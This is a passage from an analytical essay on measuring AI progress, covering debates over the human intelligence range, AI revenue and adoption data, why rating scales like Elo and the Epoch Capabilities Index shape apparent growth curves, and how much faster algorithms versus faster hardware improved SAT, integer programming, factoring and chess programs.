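Alexander had found this convincing until he saw evidence collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Thompson and colleagues measured an improvement of 38 Elo points a year, which over fifty years implies a human range of about 1,900 points. Even against a single opponent, a program improving at that rate needs about five years to raise its expected score from 36% to 64%. Go programs improved suddenly in 2015 and 2016, but they had improved gradually before that.

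*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, distinguishes the claim that humans occupy a narrow band of possible performance from the claim that crossing the band takes little development effort. Grace attributes the large differences in performance between similar brains to harmful mutations that keep appearing in every generation. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it.

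Alexander considered other explanations, including that the human range really is wide. He compared brain sizes adjusted for body size, which are about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The ratio between chimpanzees and mice is 5, larger than the ratio of 3 between humans and chimpanzees. But the difference between chimpanzees and mice is only 2, smaller than the difference of 5 between humans and chimpanzees. He didn't know whether ratios or differences were the right comparison. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent stupidity to apparent genius.

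Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't rely on the narrow range. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used human evolution to answer the objection that search spaces are exponentially vast. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to have if each gain in intelligence were ten times harder to find than the last.

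He himself called this version "incredibly oversimplified". Time is a poor measure of evolutionary effort because population size and selection strength also matter, and nobody can say whether the two gains were equal. Still, evolution searched an enormous space of designs and did not obviously slow down.

### Revenue, adoption and output

If the value of AI is growing exponentially, there should be signs of it outside tests. The clearest sign is in sales. The annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, doubling about every three months.

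The figure shows that customers paid rapidly growing sums, which would be hard to explain if the models had barely improved. But revenue also depends on prices, how much computing power the company has to serve customers, and how many customers switch from competitors. A small improvement can also raise sales greatly if it makes a product reliable enough to use for the first time. Revenue can understate progress too, because the price of a fixed level of capability keeps falling.

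Adoption has grown much more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At its average pace, Anthropic's revenue would have grown six- or sevenfold over eight months. These figures don't conflict, because the adoption survey counts a firm once whether it uses AI for a few emails or for most of its programming. Anthropic could also have grown by selling more to existing customers, selling to individuals or abroad, or taking business from its rivals. The survey provides little evidence of how capable the systems are, but it shows that most firms had yet to find a use for them.

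Data on what people produce come closer to testing the working-time argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Barak's formula would produce this gap if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and AI made coding 2.8 times as productive. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% until AI also took over the design, testing and decisions that make up the rest of the work. A count of releases doesn't measure improvements in what each one contains.

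*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which people did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks using different language models. The value they produced rose linearly with the model's release date. Most of the gain came from finishing well-paid tasks faster, and it was smaller on tasks that required planning over many steps. This counts against the idea that value per worker is already growing exponentially. However, the experiment tested people working with AI on a set of tasks, so it couldn't measure the value of longer projects that a later model might complete alone.

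The broadest measure is economic growth. Barak notes that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no lasting change from electricity, computers or the internet, even though Moore's law corresponds to growth of about 40% a year in computing. One explanation is that people remained the bottleneck while computers improved, and another is that new ideas became harder to find. For AI to double the economy in a decade, growth would have to reach about 7% a year. The forecasts Barak cites include about 0.1 percentage points of added growth a year from the economist Daron Acemoglu and about 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs.

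## The case that the shape of the curve depends on the scale

Felten measured chess programs by their ratings and found a straight line, while the working-time argument is based on an exponential curve for AI models measured in hours of human work. A third view is that neither shape means much until someone justifies the scale. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale used to measure intelligence". The same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

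Walsh called this a quibble and assumed that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" for intelligence exists, but the main question is whether one does. His remark also doesn't apply to finite-time singularities, because taking logarithms doesn't remove them.

### Order, distance and ratio

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. If you know only who came first, second and third in a race, you can't tell how far apart the runners were.

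On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A rise from 20 to 30 °C is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero. In kelvins, 20 °C is about 3.5% higher than 10 °C.

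An interval scale is enough to say that AI improves steadily, but saying that its capability doubles every year requires a ratio scale. An interval scale does allow a weaker exponential claim, that the gains grow by a constant factor. For example, readings of 100, 110, 130 and 170 have gains of 10, 20 and 40, and those gains double wherever the zero is set.

*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has trustworthy intervals. It points out that although exam marks look like a ratio scale, it would be absurd to conclude that a student who scores six out of ten is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores four. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both students can answer, the marks become 16 and 14 out of 20, and the lead shrinks from 50% to 14%, though the order of the students stays the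 same.

When we know only the order of the values, any rescaling that preserves that order is as good as any other. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 3, 4 over four years grows linearly, but raising ten to the power of each value gives 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, which is exponential growth. Taking logarithms turns it back into a straight line.

In an extreme case, someone could score each AI system by the date when the best systems first reached its level. Progress on that scale is always exactly one year per year, even if research speeds up enormously or nearly stops. Nobody would accept this as evidence of steady progress, so a scale needs some justification other than the trend it produces.

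### Two rating scales for the same chess games

Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo ratings was really an exponential rise in quality. He answered in his next post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, with a second rating system that he called ExpElo. If players A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

ExpElo exponentiates the ratings. Writing X for 10^(R/400), the same expected score becomes

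X_A / (X_A + X_B)

Elo uses the difference between two ratings and ExpElo uses their ratio, but they make identical predictions about every game.

| Elo | ExpElo | Expected score against a player rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 2,200 | 316,000 | 76% |
| 2,400 | 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 2,600 | 3,160,000 | 97% |
| 2,800 | 10,000,000 | 99% |

Felten estimated that chess programs historically gained about 50 Elo points a year. Measured in ExpElo, their ratings grew by a third each year, doubling about every 2.4 years.

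The same arithmetic applies to the 242 Elo points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in computing. Since 10^(242/400) is about 4, ten times the computing multiplies a program's winning odds by about four, where odds means the ratio of the two players' expected scores, including draws. The odds therefore grow in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.6. The same finding can be described as logarithmic returns on the Elo scale or as a power law in the odds. With computing growing by 38% a year, the odds should grow by a little over 20% a year.

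Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing brings at best linear growth in performance is therefore true of chess ratings but not of winning odds, although both come from the same games. Part of his argument still holds for the odds, because they grow with the 0.6 power of computing, which is slower than computing itself grows. But this too depends on the scale, since the square of the odds grows with the 1.2 power, faster than computing does. The odds are the better measure because they directly measure how often a player wins, while their square has no obvious use.

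Felten preferred Elo for reasons unrelated to computers. Arpad Elo proposed the system long before this debate, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on) that are each 200 Elo points wide. These are good reasons to think that nobody chose the scale to make AI progress look slow. They are weaker evidence that 200 points is the same amount of skill at every level, because officials may have made the classes equal for convenience.

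The exponentiated scale also has a point in its favor. Lewis, who credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the point, notes that it is a true ratio scale for winning odds. Unlike Elo, it has a zero at which a player would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent.

Even so, doubling a player's odds of winning doesn't necessarily mean doubling their skill. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, no matter how many games they played, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis attributes their dominance more to avoiding clear mistakes than to finding brilliant moves, and avoiding mistakes is only part of what people mean by being good at chess.

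### Error rates and perfect play

A reader of Felten's post, Sami Liedes, thought that the choice between Elo and ExpElo missed the point. He argued that we can only rank players by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure. For image recognition, for example, it is the error rate, the share of pictures a system gets wrong.

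An error rate does settle what to count, but it doesn't settle the shape of the curve. Suppose a system's error rate halves every year:

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Pictures per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 100 |

Accuracy rises by less each year, while the number of pictures per mistake doubles. All three columns are natural in Felten's sense, and which one matters depends on the user. If a user has to pay for each mistake, each year's improvement saves less money than the last, but a user who needs long runs without a mistake gets runs twice as long each year.

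Felten thought that the growth in chess would soon end on either scale, because no one can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player chooses a less than optimal move 1% of the time and games last 50 moves. The player then makes one such move every two games on average, so Felten assumed that half the games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, the player at worst draws those games and loses the rest, scoring at least 25%. A 25% score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 190 points, so perfect play can't be much further than that above the player's level.

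Ken Regan's research suggested that perfect play would rate about 3,600. At the time, Felten put the program Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero, a new program from Google's DeepMind, at perhaps 3,500. At 50 points a year, ratings would reach that ceiling within a few years. On the ExpElo scale, the same ceiling is 10^9.

The estimate was uncertain. One reader, an International Master in correspondence chess, thought AlphaZero's new style of play counted against the idea that programs were nearly perfect. He suggested testing them on positions with seven or fewer pieces, for which complete tables of the best moves exist. According to Lewis, by 2026 the top programs would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournaments use opening positions that favour one side. Such draws are consistent with a ceiling on playing strength, but two programs with the same weaknesses could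 also draw often.

Some scales have no ceiling even here. If a program kept halving its error rate, its number of moves per mistake would keep doubling. But by Felten's reasoning, a program that makes one mistake in 5,000 moves scores at least 49.5% against a perfect player, and halving its error rate would raise that minimum only to 49.75%. Progress can therefore stay exponential on a sensible scale even when further improvement has almost no practical benefit.

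### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

Researchers mostly test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Like exam marks, benchmark scores are good evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how much better it is. A model that scores zero usually has some ability, and one that scores 100% usually still has something to learn. Between those extremes, how much a gain matters depends on what the model is used for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost always right, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative even if it seldom succeeded.

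Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to get round the limits of single benchmarks with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted it from the statistics of educational testing. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

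score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that slopes differ because a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive within a narrow range, while a test with questions of varied difficulty covers a wide range less precisely.

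Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Two models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks. The method doesn't use dates or computing power, so the steady rise of the index over time was not built in.

The index's zero and unit size were free choices. Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the original scale and 19% above it on the new one. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the index is at best an interval scale.

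The distances come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the second step would take only about 1.65 times as much capability as the first. Both versions fit the benchmark data about equally well. Lewis notes that the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped straight line 86.8%. Chess officials, who had better data when they faced a similar choice, replaced the curve originally used for Elo ratings because weaker players were winning more often than it predicted.

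Lewis concedes that replacing one plausible curve with another changes only the details. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so a graph of the ranks looks much like a graph of the scores. But ranks would be a poor measure of progress, because they depend on how many models are released. A company that released its next model all at once would raise the top rank by one, but if it released a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, it would raise the top rank by a hundred.

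Felten's trick also works on the index. If E is e^C and F is e^D, the formula becomes

score = E^α / (E^α + F^α)

E predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as C, but it grows exponentially when C grows linearly. In chess, the exponentiated rating has a clear meaning because a given rating gain multiplies a player's odds by the same amount against every opponent. The index lacks this property because benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) with a slope of 0.21. A 15-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on WeirdML and about 23 on ARC-AGI.

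### Epoch AI's defence of its scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* also says that a single ECI value is meaningless by itself, but it calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that AI models could complete in METR's tests. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and as an exponential in task length.

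More data make the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a better summary of test results, but they can't show that its steps are equal, because the formula assumes how scores convert into steps. This limits an argument by a reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely to show it than the logarithm of task length, because the index draws on more varied data.

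People can at least judge how impressive a model is, but in one comparison their judgments didn't match the index. Lewis recounts that Ho and colleagues found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the scores of early models. Lewis instead argues that the index's intervals are products of its modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. The available data aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

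### Whether new tests could imitate an acceleration

The intervals matter most for claims that progress has sped up. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. Resampling the data gave a range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between the two rates, and a range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

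The acceleration also roughly coincided with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which Lewis argues could have produced some or all of it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that models always gain 5 points a year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that gives three-quarters of its weight to knowledge and the rest to reasoning rises by 7.5 points a year. If new tests raise reasoning's share to three-quarters, the index rises by 12.5 points a year, though models are improving at the same rates as before. In practice, the newest models get nearly everything right on the old tests, so the newer tests largely determine their position.

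The slopes could cause a similar problem. When models' scores are further apart on a new test, either the models' abilities have moved further apart or the test separates them more sharply. The formula can be used to distinguish these cases only on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that assumption, and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones.

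He calls his evidence "far from conclusive". He would also expect steeper slopes if the formula had handled the new tests correctly. Or the older tests might have shallow slopes only because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of those tests. He didn't recalculate the index on subsets of benchmarks, because he expected the remaining data to be too noisy to show a change even if one had occurred.

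Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests all showed an acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Epoch AI suggested that this was because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

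Lewis sees the WeirdML result as support for his argument, since a single benchmark's mix of tasks can't change over time. His reasoning is fair, but the support is weak because the record is short. Epoch AI itself warned that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have worked hardest. The evidence that progress accelerated in those two subjects is reasonably good, but the claim that AI sped up in general depends much more on the choice of tests.

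### Money, dates and costs

Temperature shows how the intervals on a scale can come to be justified. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in the same way, so early thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points. Scientists refined their instruments and theories together until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on any one liquid. Lewis hopes something similar might happen for AI, but he doesn't expect it soon. Different measures of AI give curves of different shapes, and there are few outside reference points, like freezing and boiling, to check them against.

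In the meantime, he regards economic indicators as perhaps the "least-bad" summary. Money has a true zero, and people already have reasons to care about it. The price of an upgrade reflects what it is worth to buyers, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, whereas the significance of a score of 300 on the ECI would need explaining.

Economic measures also give different results. Lewis notes that effects on employment are hard to detect, even though AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly. Extending a trend can be unreliable even when it is measured on a ratio scale. A reader of his essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current pace, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

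Some facts about progress, such as the order of systems on a given test, can be stated without a scale of capability. Rescaling doesn't change that order, but using a different test can. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Dates don't depend on the scale. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 whether the graph shows Elo or ExpElo. Forecast dates don't change either, because a straight line in Elo and the matching exponential in ExpElo reach any given level of play on the same day. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job therefore doesn't need to settle the shape of the curve.

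The cost of doing a fixed task is measured on a true ratio scale. If solving a problem took $100 of computing last year and takes $10 this year, it has become ten times cheaper, however one defines intelligence. Researchers can compare programs in the same way, by how much computing each needs to reach the same result. Lewis points out that a model that needs a tenth of the computing to match an older one is ten times as efficient, but not necessarily ten times as capable when given the older model's full computing budget.

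## Exact problem solvers: faster machines against better algorithms

The amount of computation a fixed task takes has a true zero, so it can be used to test whether progress only provides the computation for a growing search or also shrinks the search. The clearest cases are exact solvers, programs that must return a provably correct answer. Such a program either finishes or runs out of time, so it can't improve its score with good guesses.

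Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices, and a computer can carry out 10^12 steps. Trying every combination costs 2^n steps. A cleverer method might cost 1.3^n, which is still exponential. The largest n within the budget is then

12 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 40 for the first method

12 / log₁₀ 1.3 ≈ 105 for the second

| Steps available | Choices handled at 2^n | Choices handled at 1.3^n |
|---|---|---|
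| 10^12 | 40 | 105 |
| 10^13 | 43 | 114 |
| 10^15 | 50 | 132 |

With ten times the computing, the first method can handle about 3 more choices and the second about 9 more. For any given amount of computing, the second method can handle about 2.6 times as many choices as the first. Handling 105 choices by trying every combination would require a machine about 4 × 10^19 times as fast. If speed doubled every two years, that would take 130 years.

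### Satisfiability and learned clauses

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) formula has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses, such as "A is true or B is false". A solver has to find values that satisfy every clause, or prove that none exist. Chip designers can write "this circuit gives a wrong output" as a SAT formula. If a solver proves that the formula has no solution, the circuit is correct.

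Until the late 1990s, the leading exact solvers used a method from the early 1960s called DPLL, after the initials of its inventors. A DPLL solver gives one variable a value, works out which values the clauses force on other variables, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back to its latest choice and tries the other value.

This can repeat a lot of work. Suppose one clause says that if A and X are both true then Y is true, and another says that if A and X are both true then Y is false. A DPLL solver might set A to true, then choose values for B, C and D, and then set X to true and hit the contradiction. B, C and D are irrelevant to the contradiction, but the solver can run into it again for each of the eight combinations of their values. With 20 irrelevant variables, there would be about a million combinations.

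The method that replaced DPLL, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), traces each contradiction back to the choices that caused it. Here the solver would add a new clause, "A is false or X is false", and go straight back to the choice of A. The new clause follows from the old ones, so it removes no solutions, but it keeps the solver from trying any more combinations in which A and X are both true, which make up a quarter of the total. Learned clauses in real formulas usually involve more variables, and a clause with k variables rules out only one combination in 2^k. Learned clauses also take up memory, so modern solvers delete the ones that seem least useful.

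### Old solvers on new machines, and new solvers on old ones

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) measured how much of the progress in SAT solving came from better methods. They ran solvers from 1996–2003 and 2016–2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas, most of which the old solvers could not solve on the old machine.

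| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers averaged 53 formulas on the old computer. Moving them to the new computer raised the average to 80, while running new solvers on the old computer raised it to 94. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the new solvers' advantage over the new computer disappears if a formula counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solved it. Counted that way, new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new one both solved 124.

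New solvers on the new computer averaged 191, a gain of 138 over the starting point. The two separate gains, 27 and 41, add up to only 68. Hardware and algorithms therefore reinforced each other, and there is no single way to divide the progress between them. Fichte and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned some new solvers to modern machines. MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer.

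The comparison doesn't measure the effect of introducing clause learning, because all three old solvers already used it. To measure that, Fichte and colleagues ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his DPLL solver, which lacks clause learning, solved 4 formulas and his CDCL solver, which adds it, solved 98. The CDCL solver solved 31 even on the 1999 computer. Simplifying the formulas first with another program also helped, raising the DPLL solver's total on the 2019 computer to 45.

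Many recent competition formulas are too large for the 1999 machine, so the test could not include them. It therefore measures the new solvers only on problems small enough for the old hardware.

### Integer programming from 2001 to 2020

Integer programming means choosing quantities to minimise a cost within given limits, when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. An airline can't assign 2.5 crews to a flight, for example. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called a linear program. If the answer includes 2.5 crews, the solver splits the problem in two, with at most 2 crews in one branch and at least 3 in the other.

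The easier problem also gives a bound. If the best answer in a branch, with fractions allowed, is worse than a solution the solver has already found, the solver can discard the whole branch without searching it. Solvers tighten these bounds by adding constraints called cutting planes, which exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the leading solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the best results from each group. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast on average, an improvement of 22% a year from algorithms alone. To measure the hardware separately, they took a piece of code that had barely changed over the period and ran it on both a Pentium III and the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms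 and faster hardware together give a thousandfold speed-up, so a problem that took 15 minutes in 2001 took about a second in 2020.

The new solver on the modern machine was 33 times as fast as the old solver on the Pentium III on one problem and almost 44,000 times as fast on another, where the time fell from over 32 hours to under 3 seconds. Koch and colleagues saw the biggest gains where the new solver could search far fewer branches. On a problem called bell5, the number of branches fell about 750-fold, from 687,056 to 915, and the time fell 13,700-fold. Hardware accounts for a factor of 20 in that speed-up, and the smaller search accounts for nearly all of the remaining factor of about 685. On mas76, the number of branches fell only by a factor of 2.4, and the total speed-up was 57. The speed-up follows the reduction in branches less closely on other problems. On air05, the new solver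 searched slightly more branches and was still 209 times as fast.

The average factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within 24 hours. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard public collection, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few slow cases). A speed-up factor that includes such problems depends on how one counts failures. With a one-hour limit, and each failure counted as one hour, the factor on this collection is 37. With a 24-hour limit, and each failure counted as 100 times the limit, it is 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately.

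They also found that only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours to solve. With twelve times the computing time, the old solvers therefore solved 14 more problems, while new algorithms solved 149 more in a single collection. They concluded that faster machines mostly speed up work on problems that could already be solved, and that solving new ones takes better algorithms. Linear programs, by contrast, need no exponential search, and the old solvers could eventually solve every one in the test given enough time and memory.

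Developers had tuned the new solvers on these public collections, which may exaggerate the progress. Commercial interests are a problem for older figures too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the benchmark and did the analysis for a well-known 21-year record of solver speeds. Other estimates are larger than Koch's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, from hardware and algorithms combined.

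### Worst cases and typical cases

If a method's running time grows as 2^n, where n is the number of yes-or-no choices, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more choices in the same time. If the running time grows as 1.3^n, the same speed-up adds about 26. Even a trillionfold speed-up would take the first method only from 40 choices to 80. Yet according to *Operational Research* (2023), people were routinely solving real integer programs with thousands of variables by the end of the 1990s. A thousand yes-or-no choices have about 10^301 combinations, so the solvers must have ruled out almost all of them without checking them one by one.

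This may seem to conflict with the theory, because SAT and integer programming are both NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, but nobody has proved it.

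If they are right, every exact method is slow on some SAT formulas, but a method could still be fast on most of the formulas people care about. NP-hardness also doesn't fix the base of the exponential. A method that took 1.01^n steps would still be exponential, but it could handle about 2,800 choices in 10^12 steps. A user who doesn't need a proof can often get a good answer much sooner.

Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that a leading 1994 solver took 311 seconds on one SAT formula, while Grasp, the 1996 solver that introduced clause learning, took 0.02 seconds. No solver tested from 1994 to 2008 could solve c6288, another formula in the same set. Whole families of integer programs are also known to be hard. *Operational Research* gives the example of "market split" problems, which proved especially difficult for the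 standard methods.

Some individual problems have remained unsolved for decades. In slides about their study, Koch and colleagues discuss dano3mip, a network problem with 24 points. Each point needs two outgoing and two incoming links, and the aim is to minimize the load on the busiest link. There are only 552 possible links, but nobody had found a provably best solution. For another problem, t1717, researchers used 103,680 processor cores and found better solutions several times without proving that any was the best.

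The easy cases may partly reflect how people choose their problems. Koch and colleagues note that users build their models around what current solvers can handle, so the collections contain too few models that solvers can't yet solve. The difficulty of a "typical" problem therefore depends partly on the solvers available.

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician who has benchmarked these programs for decades, has run more recent tests. His slides, *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, updated March 2026), list results for the same 240 problems with a two-hour limit on a 12-core desktop computer. The best program listed, COPT, solved 219, while the leading free solvers solved between 136 and 162. Cardinal Operations launched COPT only in 2019, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*. COPT may not be the overall leader, because the table omits Gurobi, which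 solved 227 on a different computer in 2023. With so few problems left unsolved, this collection can no longer show much further progress.

Mittelmann's slides also include a test of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind the recent growth in AI computing. On 233 problems, the solver cuOpt, running on an Nvidia H100 GPU, found valid solutions to 225 but proved only 57 of them optimal. HiGHS, a free solver running on an ordinary processor, found valid solutions to 212 and proved 97 optimal. The GPU solver did worse at proving optimality, which requires an exhaustive search to rule out any better solution. But the two programs use different methods, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

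### Factoring records

Factoring a large number is another exact problem, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root takes about 10^(d/2) steps for a number with d digits, so ten times as much computing lets us factor numbers only two digits longer.

The number field sieve, the best known general method for ordinary computers, collects relations between many smaller numbers that are easier to factor and combines them to factor the large one. For a number N, its cost grows roughly as

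exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of digits, but faster than any fixed power of it. According to the formula, each tenfold increase in computing adds about 16 digits when the numbers are 100 to 150 digits long, and about 22 when they are 200 to 250. With exhaustive search, each tenfold increase adds the same number of digits at any length. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, so this does not imply that SAT has a similar shortcut.

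Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over the two decades to 2013, while the computing used for each record rose about ten-thousandfold. Under the formula, going from 120 to 230 digits should multiply the work by about 600,000. The difference suggests that better methods account for part of the progress. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a slowly changing factor and Grace had to convert between two units of computing.

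The records then slowed. The 2009 record was RSA-768, which has 232 digits. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reported factoring numbers with 240 and 250 digits, a gain of fewer than two digits a year. The 240-digit factorization took much less computation than the team had expected from earlier records, thanks to variations in the algorithm and well-chosen settings. By the formula, the 250-digit number needed only about six times the work of the 2009 record. The slowdown therefore probably has more to do with how much computing people were willing to use than with the difficulty of the larger numbers. A public factoring challenge that had encouraged many of the earlier records ended in 2007.

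### Modern chess programs on a 1994 computer

Chess programs allow a similar comparison, although they aren't exact solvers because they don't prove that their moves are the best. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue beat him using specialised hardware that examined 200 million positions a second.

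This complicates their finding that growth in computing accounts for most of the rise in chess ratings. If the 1994 computer examined 10,000 positions a second, their fitted line would give it a rating of about 2,050, far below a world champion's. The line can't separate the effect of better methods from that of faster machines. Grace found a smaller but more direct example of better methods in the Rybka chess program. On equivalent hardware, a later version was about 200 Elo points stronger than the one that led the field in 2006.

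### Two surveys of algorithmic progress

People may write about SAT and integer programming because they are success stories. Grace tried to look more widely, at SAT, board games, factoring, physics simulations, integer programming and machine learning. She estimated that gains from algorithms were generally 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, and that the algorithmic gains arrived fairly smoothly over the years.

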